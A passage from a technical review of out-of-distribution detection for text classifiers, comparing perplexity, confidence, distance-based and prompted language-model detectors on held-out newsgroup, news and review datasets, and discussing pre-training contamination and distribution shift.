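Detectors failed most clearly in Arora and colleagues' own tests on deliberately altered text. They compared ordinary MNLI sentence pairs with five sets they class as background shifts. On one, built from fixed sentence templates, perplexity scored an AUROC of 98% and MSP 55%. On the other four, which add spelling errors or stock phrases, MSP did better than perplexity but never exceeded 62%, and perplexity fell below 50% each time. When the added text was "and true is true" repeated five times, perplexity scored 19.6%, so the detector usually rated the altered pairs as more familiar than the originals. Once a language model has read a phrase a few times, it can easily predict the next repetition. Arora and colleagues warn that someone could use repetition to get past such a detector.

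Perplexity thus measures how predictable a text is, and a text from a new source can be more predictable than the known ones.

### Eight detectors on newsgroups and reviews

Baran and colleagues tested more detectors, eight in all. For semantic shift they used the same three newsgroup subjects as PnPOOD, and for background shift the same three review collections as Arora and colleagues. Within each group of three, they used each dataset in turn as the known data and the other two as OOD. They trained a RoBERTa classifier five times for each dataset, and all the detectors use it. The table shows AUROC averaged over the six pairs for each kind of shift.

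| Detector | What it measures | Newsgroup subjects | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Internal features combined with the classifier's outputs | 98.1 | 91.2 |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training documents | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| Energy | Overall level of the outputs | 95.7 | 81.3 |
| ReAct | Outputs after cutting off unusually large internal values | 95.6 | 81.7 |
| GradNorm | Size of the gradients in the last layer | 95.2 | 72.2 |
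| MSP | Top probability | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| KL-Matching | Distance from the typical probabilities of each class | 78.2 | 49.7 |
| DICE | Outputs after removing some of the weights | 53.3 | 47.8 |

Part of the ranking changes with the shift. GradNorm beat MSP on all six newsgroup pairs but lost to it on all six review pairs, by 10 points on average. Energy also beat MSP on newsgroups and lost to it on reviews, but the review deficit was at most about one point, within the variation between training runs. The top and bottom of the ranking are more stable. KNN and ViM ranked in the top two on all twelve pairs. ViM was first on every newsgroup pair, and each was first on three review pairs. KL-Matching and DICE did worse than MSP on all twelve pairs.

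Baran and colleagues did not test perplexity, so their results can't confirm the reversal that Arora and colleagues found, but they do show how much MSP depends on the classifier. MSP scored between 90% and 96% on the newsgroup subjects, compared with 61% to 67% in the PnPOOD study. Their classifier for the computer groups put 89% of posts in the right group, compared with 46% for the earlier one. On reviews, MSP scored between 3 and 18 points higher than Arora and colleagues reported for the same pairs of sources. These scores are still lower than Arora and colleagues' perplexity scores on all six review pairs, although the two studies prepared their data differently.

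### Before and after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues tested MSP and perplexity on eight datasets and added detectors that measure distances between documents. A pre-trained model such as RoBERTa turns each document into a list of numbers, called features. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled documents to make the features more useful for the classification task. Chen and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest known class with features from before and after fine-tuning, then combined the two distances in a method called GNOME.

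Their background tests pair SST-2 with IMDB and, for abusive-language detection, tweets with Wikipedia comments. Among the semantic tests, only HuffPost and AG News use held-out categories. The other two, CLINC150 and ROSTD, come with separate out-of-scope requests to a digital assistant. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Known data | Shift | MSP | Perplexity | Distance, before | Distance, after | GNOME |
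|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Background | 67.9 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 69.9 | 100.0 |
| IMDB | Background | 74.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Tweets | Background | 48.8 | 34.6 | 90.6 | 65.8 | 89.6 |
| Wikipedia comments | Background | 71.1 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 62.4 | 81.1 |
| HuffPost | Semantic | 75.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| AG News | Semantic | 64.8 | 50.7 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 73.8 |
| ROSTD | Semantic | 75.4 | 85.1 | 95.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
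| CLINC150 | Semantic | 95.7 | 50.5 | 82.7 | 97.6 | 96.8 |

The HuffPost entry after fine-tuning is a correction. The published table gives 3.41, but its average for that detector implies about 83.4.

The reversal between MSP and perplexity holds on six of the eight datasets, including both with held-out news categories. The HuffPost figures are close to those of Arora and colleagues. One exception is the tweet dataset. A language model trained on tweets assigned lower perplexity to Wikipedia comments than to other tweets, probably because the comments are longer and more regular. Perplexity worked well when the model was trained on Wikipedia comments and tweets were the out-of-distribution data. The other exception is ROSTD, where the out-of-scope requests may differ from the known ones in phrasing as well as purpose.

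The ranking of the two distance scores reverses more consistently. The score using features from before fine-tuning did better on all four background shifts, and the score using features from after fine-tuning did better on all four semantic shifts. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning helps detect new classes of images.

To look for the cause, Chen and colleagues saved the model at several points during fine-tuning on SST-2. At each point they tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the features how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property matters much for judging a review. As accuracy on SST-2 rose, the features lost information about both properties, and detection of IMDB reviews got worse. In the derivation's terms, fine-tuning brings a real network closer to the ideal classifier, in which background cancels.

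That evidence is a correlation, so they also tried three fine-tuning methods that preserve more of the original features. Across the background tests, the ordinary fine-tuned model accepted 81% of OOD texts when its threshold was set to accept 95% of known ones. The three alternatives reduced this to 78%, 76% and 60%. This supports the explanation, though all three still accepted far more OOD texts than the 30% accepted with the original features.

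#### How GNOME combines the two distances

The two distances are on different scales, so GNOME first standardises each one using known validation documents. If D is a distance and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on those documents, the anomaly score is

G(x) = ½ [(D_before − μ_before)/σ_before + (D_after − μ_after)/σ_after].

Suppose a document has a distance of 1,200 before fine-tuning, where known documents average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100. After fine-tuning its distance is 30, where known documents average 20 with a standard deviation of 10. The standardised distances are 2 and 1, so their mean, G, is 1.5. Without standardising, the distance before fine-tuning would determine almost all of G because its values are much larger. GNOME needs no OOD examples to set the weights, because both distances count equally.

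GNOME had the best average AUROC of the methods tested, at 89%, compared with 84% for the distance computed before fine-tuning and 80% for the distance computed after it. On most datasets, GNOME came close to the better of the two distances. The main exception was HuffPost, where adding the features from before fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 8 points, so someone who expected only new news categories would do better with the fine-tuned features alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a user who knows what kind of shift to expect could adjust the weights.

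How poorly the earlier features perform on new classes depends partly on how the model summarises a document. Chen and colleagues first used the features of a single special token. Averaging over all the words in the first and last layers instead lowered the share of OOD texts accepted in the semantic tests from 71% to 48%, but raised it in the background tests from 30% to 36%. Fine-tuned features were still better in the semantic tests, at 34%, but by a much smaller margin.

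Chen and colleagues also trained on all 20 newsgroups and took the OOD texts from other datasets. With 95% of newsgroup posts accepted, MSP let through 50% of the OOD texts, the distance on fine-tuned features let through 16%, and the distance on features from before fine-tuning let through 0.01%. They conclude that background shift dominates this test, which is plausible because the posts average 289 words and the OOD texts between 10 and 48. An experimenter who chose a detector by this result would pick the distance on features from before fine-tuning, even though it scored 57.5% on the held-out HuffPost categories, 18 points below MSP.

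## Pre-trained language models that have already read about the held-out class

Developers pre-train models such as RoBERTa on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. When an experimenter holds out sci.space by removing it from the labelled data, the model has already processed a great deal of text about rockets and satellites.

A class can be new because it has no labelled examples, because the model's instructions do not name it, or because the pre-training data contain no text about it. In practice, a class can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

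| Test | Labelled examples of the new class? | Class named to the model? | Text about it in pre-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on known classes | No | No | No pre-training |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on known classes | No | No | Almost certainly |
| Language model given the known class names | No | No | Almost certainly |
| Language model given all the class names | No | Yes | Almost certainly |
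| Subject that arose after pre-training | No | No | No |

Few of the detectors in earlier tests belong in the first row. Even DOC, from 2017, used word vectors pre-trained on news, so a word such as "orbit" could have a useful vector before the network was trained on any newsgroup posts.

### Detection by distance

Most detectors built on RoBERTa first fine-tune it on the known classes. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tested whether this step helps. They used RoBERTa as released to compute an embedding of each document, a list of numbers that represents it. A document counts as OOD if its embedding is far from those of the known documents. They call this "zero-shot" detection because the model is not trained any further, although the detector still needs known documents to measure distances from.

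They measured distance in two ways. The nearest-neighbour score is

S(x) = −‖z − z_k‖,

where z is the document's embedding scaled to length 1 and z_k is the scaled embedding of its k-th nearest known document. Two embeddings at an angle of 10° are 0.17 apart, and two at 60° are 1 apart. The method needs no class labels, and it worked best with k = 1, which uses only the single closest document.

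The formula for the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre is

D(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

h is the unscaled embedding, μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much known documents vary in each direction. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A post that differs from the hockey centre by 4 and 0.5 has a distance of 16/4 + 0.25/0.25 = 5. A post that differs by 2 and 2 has a distance of 4/4 + 4/0.25 = 17. The second post is closer to the centre in a straight line, but it is more unusual because known posts vary very little in the second number.

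### Other datasets and held-out categories

Uppaal and colleagues used all 20 newsgroups as the known data and took OOD texts from seven other datasets. On six of them, both distances had an AUROC that rounded to 100.0%, and detectors set to accept 95% of newsgroup posts accepted none of the OOD texts. On the seventh, IMDB, the AUROC was about 99%, probably because its film reviews are closer in length to newsgroup posts than the other texts are. After ordinary fine-tuning, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted between 16% and 41% of the OOD texts, depending on the dataset.

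They also ran a held-out-class test on HuffPost news instead of newsgroups. They trained on 17 categories and held out 24, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the split. The table shows how AUROC changed with the number of epochs (passes through the training data).

| Known data | New data | Distance | No fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
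| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | Nearest neighbour | 100.0 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| | | Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 96.1 | 94.5 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | Nearest neighbour | 96.7 | 89.4 | 86.5 |
| | | Mahalanobis | 99.6 | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| HuffPost, 17 categories | HuffPost, 24 others | Nearest neighbour | 81.6 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| | | Mahalanobis | 55.0 | 82.9 | 88.7 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse when the new texts came from another dataset and better when they came from held-out categories of the same dataset. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on other pairs of datasets. The difference between the two settings is especially clear for HuffPost. Without fine-tuning, the model separated HuffPost news from newsgroup posts perfectly, but its accuracy at separating one set of HuffPost categories from another by Mahalanobis distance was close to chance.

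The angles between embeddings help to explain this. Before fine-tuning, the centres of any two newsgroups were on average only 1.5° apart, while a typical post was 4.3° from the centre of its own group, so all 20 groups overlapped in one narrow cluster. Texts from another source fall outside such a cluster, but a held-out class from the same source falls inside it. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the centres were 91° apart and a typical post was 20° from its own centre. On HuffPost, the angle between centres rose similarly, from 3° to 89°.

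The tight cluster may also explain why the Mahalanobis distance did so much worse than the nearest-neighbour distance on HuffPost before fine-tuning. If the class centres nearly coincide, the distance to the closest one is almost the same as the distance to the middle of the whole collection. The nearest-neighbour distance can still reflect small local groupings, such as several stories about one election.

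RoBERTa's pre-training data almost certainly included text about weddings, travel and food, three of the held-out subjects, but this did not make them easy to detect with the unmodified model. Pre-training probably helped indirectly, by producing features that distinguish many subjects and that fine-tuning on the known categories then made more prominent.

The 92% result on HuffPost comes from one split and one training run, so it may not be typical of news categories. The split may also be easier than a random one, because the known categories include politics, crime, business and world news, while many of the held-out ones concern lifestyle.

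Anyone who needs both classification and detection has to compromise. The unmodified model cannot assign labels, and training only a classifier on top of it reached 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after 10. Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early, but on 20 Newsgroups against RTE, most of the loss in detection came in the first epoch, after which accuracy was only 79%. Stopping there instead of after 10 epochs would raise AUROC by one or two points and lower accuracy by seven.

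### Advertisements and larger models

Larger models pre-trained on more text do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) held out misc.forsale and treated the other 19 newsgroups as a single normal class. They computed 33 kinds of embedding, 30 of them from Llama, Mistral and OpenAI models, and passed each to ten anomaly detectors, including nearest neighbours.

Averaged over the ten detectors, AUROC ranged from 47% to 72%. OpenAI's largest embedding model scored 52%. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 56% and beat 16 of the 30 embeddings from the newer models. These averages do not show the best result each embedding could give, because a single detector may score well above the average.

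The models had surely processed many advertisements during pre-training, but the low scores probably have more to do with the overlap between misc.forsale and the known groups. When 19 groups are pooled into one normal class, almost any topic in an advertisement has close neighbours in that class. On DBpedia, where one class was normal and four others were anomalies, OpenAI's largest model averaged between 88% and 94%.

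How the researchers adapted a model also affected its score. One version of Mistral scored 72% using the embedding of the token that marks the end of the text. The score was 53% after further training on labelled text pairs, which teaches a model to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. Such training might move an advertisement for a disk drive closer to other posts about disk drives, which would be useful for a search engine but would make this held-out class harder to detect.

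### Asking whether a text fits any known class

Prompted language models, which Rodrigues and Vas tested on requests, can also act as detectors for news. In *AD-LLM*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2024) prompted three models to give an explanation and then an anomaly score for each text, using news datasets with one category held out. One version of the prompt named only the known categories, and the other also named the held-out one.

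The table gives AUROC in percent. For each dataset, the last row gives the best test score among 18 detectors trained on known documents. Choosing the detector by its test score somewhat overstates how well the trained detectors perform.

| Detector | Names in the prompt | AG News, "World" held out | BBC News, "Entertainment" held out | N24 News, "Food" held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Known only | 82.3 | 79.1 | 62.7 |
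| | Known and held out | 87.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o | Known only | 93.3 | 95.7 | 76.7 |
| | Known and held out | 92.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Known only | 91.0 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| | Known and held out | 92.7 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
| Best trained detector | None | 92.3 | 97.3 | 83.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 consistently outperform the trained detectors. On these news datasets, that result depends heavily on giving the language models the name of the held-out category. When they were given only the names of the known categories, the best trained detector beat all three models on BBC News and N24 News, and GPT-4o led by one point on AG News.

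The largest effect is on N24 News, which has 23 known categories from the *New York Times*. Adding the name of the held-out category, "Food", to the prompt raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 22 points. The model could recognise an article about food, but without the name it had to judge whether the article also fitted "Travel", "Style", "Health" or "Well". On AG News the extra name made no real difference to GPT-4o, perhaps because "World" is a vague description of an article's content.

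Better descriptions of the known categories recovered about half of this gain. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of the 23 known categories, and adding them to the prompt raised its AUROC on N24 News from 76.7% to 87.9%, with the held-out category still unnamed. Much of the original difficulty therefore came from vague category names. On the other two news datasets, the descriptions changed its score by less than one point.

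Some texts also produced errors. Given a report about an Aboriginal-owned tour company in Australia, Llama 3.1 repeated that travel was not on the list and that "Sports" was the closest category until it reached its output limit. Yang and colleagues excluded such failures from the scores. These failures were usually rare, but Llama 3.1 failed on nearly 5% of N24 News when the prompt named every category. If texts that fit no category cause more failures than others, excluding the failures makes detection look better than it is.

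*Text Meets Topology* includes a similar test on networks of linked documents. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash received only the names of the known classes and gave a verdict without a score, so the paper compares each model's false-positive rate with that of its own trained detector, TNT-OOD, at the same recall.

| Network | GPT-4o mini | TNT-OOD at the same recall | Gemini 2.5 Flash | TNT-OOD at the same recall |
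|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (computer science papers) | 34.9 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 17.3 |
| WikiCS (Wikipedia articles) | 51.3 | 30.4 | 34.3 | 24.4 |

TNT-OOD made fewer errors in every comparison, though it could use labelled training documents and the links between documents. Wikipedia is a standard source of pre-training text, so both language models had probably been trained on many of the WikiCS articles. They still had trouble identifying articles outside the listed classes. All five language models in these two studies date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

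### Closer to zero-shot classification

Costache and colleagues divide classes into four types by what is available during training. The examples in the last column assume an ordinary classifier trained to recognise hockey, motorcycles and medicine.

| Type of class | What is available during training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples | Hockey |
| Known unknown | Examples without class labels | Unlabelled texts on other subjects, used as a background class |
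| Unknown known | Knowledge that the class exists, but no examples | Space, if its name is on the list |
| Unknown unknown | Neither examples nor knowledge that the class exists | COVID-19, if training ended before the outbreak |

Zero-shot classification assigns documents to unknown known classes, using what a model has learned elsewhere about the meaning of the class names. Open-set classification rejects documents from unknown unknown classes, and is what a held-out-class test is supposed to measure.

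A prompted language model fits this scheme awkwardly. If the prompt names "Food", the category is an unknown known and the task is zero-shot classification. If it doesn't, "Food" is an unknown unknown according to the instructions, but it also resembles a known unknown because the pre-training data contain plenty of unlabelled text about food.

If a model receives only the names "Sports" and "Business", with no labelled examples, these known classes are also unknown knowns. They differ from a held-out class only in that the experimenter gave the model their names. The experimenter can swap a known class with a held-out one by changing the names, without changing the model, whereas a classifier such as DOC would need new training.

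In one zero-shot classification method that Costache and colleagues describe, a model scores each class name by judging whether the text implies a sentence such as "this text is about politics". The name with the highest score becomes the label. Adding a rule that rejects a text when every score is low turns this classifier into a detector. The model needs a good understanding of the known class names, but the rejected subject does not have to be unfamiliar to it.

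Semi-supervised methods train on unlabelled documents from the new classes, which Costache and colleagues consider a clear advantage over open-set methods. The same argument applies to pre-training, so a comparison between an older network and a large language model partly reflects how much text about the held-out class each has processed.

### Posts in the pre-training data and subjects that came later

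A model's training data may cover the subject of the held-out class without including the test documents. For example, it may contain millions of pages about space but no posts from sci.space. If it does include the posts, perhaps with the newsgroup names in their headers, the model may be able to recall where they came from. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data "contamination".

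The evidence that language models were trained on 20 Newsgroups is circumstantial. The collection is old, and many copies of it are online. A direct check would search the training corpus for long word sequences from the posts. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) traces this kind of check to early work on large language models, but notes that the field has no agreed definition of contamination or standard method. The search also requires access to the corpus, which the developers of many models do not provide.

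Any match would need careful interpretation, because the sequence may come from a quotation or cross-post of the text. An exact search would also miss original posts in the corpus if the experimenter used a version of the dataset with stemmed words.

Contamination could make detection easier or harder, depending on the detector. A prompted model that has memorised a post might identify its newsgroup and flag that the group is not on the list. A perplexity detector could do worse, because memorised text has low perplexity and can be mistaken for in-distribution text. Distance detectors could do better or worse.

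The cleanest solution is to test on a subject that arose after pre-training ended. COVID-19 would work for RoBERTa, released in 2019 before the outbreak. An experimenter could fine-tune RoBERTa on older news categories and then see whether it detects articles about the pandemic. The in-distribution test set should include articles on old subjects from the same months of 2020. Otherwise the detector might be responding to new names and events in general rather than to the new subject.

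Splitting documents by date does not guarantee a test class that the language model has never read about, because its pre-training text may include documents from after the split. *Text Meets Topology* divides a network of research papers by year of publication, but does not tie the years to the end of the text encoder's pre-training. *HINT3* accidentally comes closer with a question about lockdown sent to a mattress shop. But a single question can't show how often a chatbot would miss a new subject, and the words "lockdown" and "delivery" were already in use before the situation it asked about.

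### Whether categories still define what is out-of-distribution

In *OODBench*, a study of vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that older tests assume a closed list of categories, so that experimenters can find a category outside it. A model trained on images and captions from the open web has no such list. Its concepts have no sharp boundaries, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data to prove that a category was absent. Even a very rare category may have appeared in that data, and a test that uses one may have little relevance to actual use.

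They propose asking how well training covered an image's meaning, instead of whether it included the category. They define an object as OOD if it is incidental to the main scene or appears in an unusual form. A bicycle half hidden behind a wedding party could qualify, even though every such model was trained on many pictures of bicycles.

To find these cases, they use models that score how well an image x matches a caption c. They relate the score to pointwise mutual information,

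PMI(x, c) = log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))],

which is high when an image and a caption occur together more often than chance would predict. If they occur together eight times as often as chance, the PMI is log 8, or about 2.1. If they occur together exactly as often as chance, it is 0. Objects with unusually weak scores become candidates, and people then check them. The resulting benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, on which ten current models performed markedly worse than on ordinary images.

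Under this definition, the benchmark tests whether a model can generalise to difficult examples of familiar categories. The model should recognise the half-hidden bicycle, whereas in a held-out-class test it should reject a post from the held-out newsgroup. The method is also somewhat circular, because it uses images that similar models already matched poorly with their captions. Human checking confirms that these images meet the definition, but does not make them a representative sample of difficult images.

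The objection to categories is strongest for a general-purpose assistant, which has no list of labels to hold a class out from. A text classifier usually has such a list. If a company sorts messages among hockey, motorcycle and medical desks, a message about a satellite launch belongs to none of them, whatever the model processed during pre-training. Uppaal and colleagues likewise define the known distribution by the task's dataset rather than the pre-training data.

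Pre-training exposure therefore does not invalidate a held-out-class test of whether a system can tell which documents fit its current labels. The experimenter can use a model that has read about space, since the company would use the same model in practice. The experimenter still has to keep the held-out class's name out of the prompt, as the 22-point gain on N24 News shows, unless the company could also have listed that subject in advance.

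Exposure matters more when someone uses the score to predict performance on subjects that do not yet exist. A detector that rejects satellite posts may rely on features learned from space texts in pre-training, and it would have no such features for the next unforeseen event. Prompted models might do better, because they can compare a text with the names of the known classes even when its subject is unfamiliar. Testing the same model on subjects from before and after the end of its pre-training, matched as closely as possible for similarity to the known classes, would show how much its performance differs between them.

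## Shifts that were not made by removing a class

In a held-out-class test, the new class arrives all at once, often makes up a large share of the documents, and comes from the same source as the known classes. In actual use, a new subject may start with a handful of documents, and many other changes involve no new subject. The table shows the main kinds of change for a company that sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and returns.

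| Change | Example | Does an existing label fit? | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new subject emerges gradually | A few customers, then hundreds, ask about a data breach | No | Flag the message |
| A known subject in new wording | Customers start using the name of a new payment app | Yes, billing | Label it |
| A new source | Messages come from a chat window instead of email | Yes | Label it |
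| Changed class proportions | Returns rise sharply after Christmas | Yes | Label it |
| A mixture | The breach brings in new customers who write by chat, some of them about their bills | For some messages | Label some and flag others |

A held-out-class test covers only the first row of the table, without the gradual growth. Tests of how well models generalise are often just as narrow. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that most image datasets for testing generalisation contain only one kind of shift. They also describe a shift missing from the table, in which a word becomes a better or worse guide to the label. In MNLI, for example, sentence pairs with a negation word are often contradictions, and a classifier that relies on this will fail where the link is weaker.

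A change in class proportions alone can change a detector's false alarm rate. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of messages about billing and delivery but 25% of those about returns, which customers describe in more varied ways. If returns grow from 10% to 40% of all messages and no new topics appear, the share of all messages wrongly flagged rises from 7% to 13%.

### Holding out a whole source

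Two studies from 2026 hold out a source of text instead of a class. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that label prompts to a language model as malicious or benign. It used 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Each classifier's input was a language model's internal activations on the prompt.

In the usual evaluation, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time, training on the others and testing on it. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B and a simple linear classifier, AUROC was 0.997 on held-out test data from datasets used in training and 0.912 on datasets that were left out. Across four language models, the drop from ordinary cross-validation ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

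These two AUROC figures cover different prompts, because only six datasets supplied test data for the first. Cross-validation gave almost the same result as the first, 0.996. The 0.912 also comes from ranking together scores from many separately trained classifiers, and differences in their scales could lower it. Accuracy on single datasets avoids that problem, and it fell by 1 to 25 points on the six datasets with their own test data.

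Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a classifier can predict a prompt's label by recognising its dataset. A separate classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. The names and addresses in newsgroup posts can similarly help a classifier predict the label.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell human writing from language-model text and tested it under a smaller and a larger shift. For the smaller shift, they trained on nine of the ten domains in the MAGE benchmark and tested on the tenth. The same language models wrote the machine text throughout, so only the domain changed. For the larger shift, they trained on one benchmark and tested on another, which could also introduce text from different language models.

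The classifier did clearly worse on all ten left-out domains, but its performance usually fell more on another benchmark. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts it caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones.

| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten domains) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five domains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
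| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

Some of these failures do not show up in AUROC. The classifier trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 92% on FAID but caught only 4.2% of its machine-written texts. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to human writing from unfamiliar domains, most of which the classifier confidently labelled as machine-written. AUROC can stay high if the machine-written texts score slightly higher still, but any threshold that catches many of them then also flags many human texts.

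Both studies test classification under shift, not the detection of new classes, because every prompt is still either malicious or benign and every text is still either human-written or machine-written.

The studies do show a weakness in how held-out-class tests use known documents. These documents normally come from the same source as the training data, which makes them easy for the detector to accept. If known documents from a new source get more erratic scores, as they did in these experiments, a detector will probably produce more false alarms in use than in the test.

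### Known subjects that drift over time

Text from the same source can also change over time. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) reviews earlier studies of legal, biomedical and abusive text that examined how classifiers lose accuracy when the test documents are newer than the training documents. Classifiers of social media rumours lose accuracy partly because new topics appear.

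*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) measured such a drift with detectors of AI-written text. Recent text known to be human-written is hard to collect because so many people now use language models. The researchers therefore pretended that language models had spread in 2010. They trained a detector on human writing up to that year and applied it to later research abstracts written by people. The detector estimated that 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% of those from 2020 were AI-written, although the true figure was zero in both years. A method that adapted to the incoming text had a stable error over the decade.

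This is again a classification task, but the same drift could cause a detector of new subjects to flag later documents on old subjects because people had begun to write differently. The by-date split of 20 Newsgroups is only a weak test of this, since all its posts come from a short period.

### Whether a classifier can know what is new

Drift mostly concerns documents that a detector should accept. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise another objection in *Position*, about those it should flag. They argue that training a classifier to separate known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes a new one. In their example, a classifier for cats and dogs can confidently label a photograph of an airplane "cat" if the picture contains some feature that separates cats from dogs, even though the airplane looks like neither.

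Most detectors built on such a classifier rely either on distance from the training documents or, like MSP, on uncertainty about which known label to choose. Neither signal directly measures whether the document comes from a different distribution. If a share π of incoming documents is new, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of document x among known and new documents, Bayes' rule gives

P(new | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)].

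Training on known documents can at best provide p(x). The other two quantities depend on documents that nobody has collected yet.

Scoring documents by p(x), or by perplexity, does not guarantee the best detection, even when p(x) is known exactly. Suppose each document is a single number, and that known and new documents follow normal distributions centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the exact p(x) flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 86%. A detector that flags only large positive numbers reaches 92%, but choosing that direction requires some knowledge of the new documents.

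#### The experiments

Nearly all the experiments in the extended version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* use images, and one is a small held-out-class test. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance separated photographs of dogs from these known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely.

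In larger tests, they took models trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and showed them images of other classes. To measure how well the models' features distinguished the two groups, they trained a linear classifier on those features using labelled examples of both. They treated its shortfall from a perfect AUROC as error that no detector based on those features could remove. This error was over 5 points even for the largest model, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data. However, this is strictly a limit for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might separate the groups better.

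Actual detectors did worse than this limit, largely because they also used features irrelevant to the difference. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of new images made detection worse on others. Tuning a detector on one held-out class could therefore make it worse at detecting another.

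Uncertainty methods can mistake ambiguous known inputs, such as photographs that contain several labelled objects, for OOD ones. When all the known images were ambiguous in this way, the methods' AUROC was only about 60%. A newsgroup post that could belong to either hardware group causes the same problem. The methods can also miss OOD inputs that a model labels confidently. Across 14 models, they accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average when set to accept 95% of known images.

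The one text experiment used a language model trained on MNLI, with OOD texts from SNLI and QNLI. At the same level of recall, the uncertainty methods accepted at least 95% of the SNLI texts and 92% of the QNLI texts. The SNLI result is weak evidence about new classes, because SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI and the model may have been right to accept the SNLI sentence pairs. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may answer it, so it is a better example of a task the model did not learn.

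#### Proposed remedies

Li, Lu and colleagues also tested several standard remedies. One of them, Outlier Exposure, improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. The model can also assign low confidence to unfamiliar input that it should have labelled. In the help-desk example, the system would detect the data breach more reliably but make more mistakes on billing questions that arrive by chat.

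Adding an "other" class works when its examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and cups and skyscrapers served as "other". The model recognised bottles and cans as "other", but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A third remedy is to estimate how much of the model's uncertainty comes from having too little training data. This part of the uncertainty shrinks as developers collect more examples of the known classes, even though new classes can still appear, and detection got worse as it shrank.

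The best detector in the tests by Baran and colleagues was nearly perfect on newsgroup subjects, but training on known classes does not guarantee such a result. A good score for one held-out class is therefore weak evidence about the next, which may differ from the known classes in ways that the classifier's features do not capture.

### Two replies

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes its findings as complementary to this argument. For the text experiments, Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups with comp.sys.mac.hardware held out. Three detectors that used only known documents had AUROCs between 51% and 60%, while a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups reached 88%. Most of the information needed to recognise Mac posts was present, but the detectors could not identify which part of it to use.

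That 29-point gap was the largest in his uncontaminated tests. In most of the others where the new classes were close to the known ones, the gap was 2 to 10 points, and for house numbers against ordinary photographs it was close to zero. The problem that Li, Lu and colleagues describe seems to vary greatly with the held-out class, and can be small.

Balachandran's main concern is an error in building the test. His detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 33% on memos, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The training documents included memos, so the test penalized the detector for correctly treating them as familiar. After he removed the memos and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 91%.

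He proposes a check for this mistake that does not require retraining the main model. If a classifier with labels separates the supposedly new class almost perfectly while every ordinary detector scores below 65%, the class has probably leaked into the training data. In controlled image tests, the check caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It correctly did not flag the Mac hardware test, because even the classifier with labels could not separate that group perfectly. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, so others still need to test the check.

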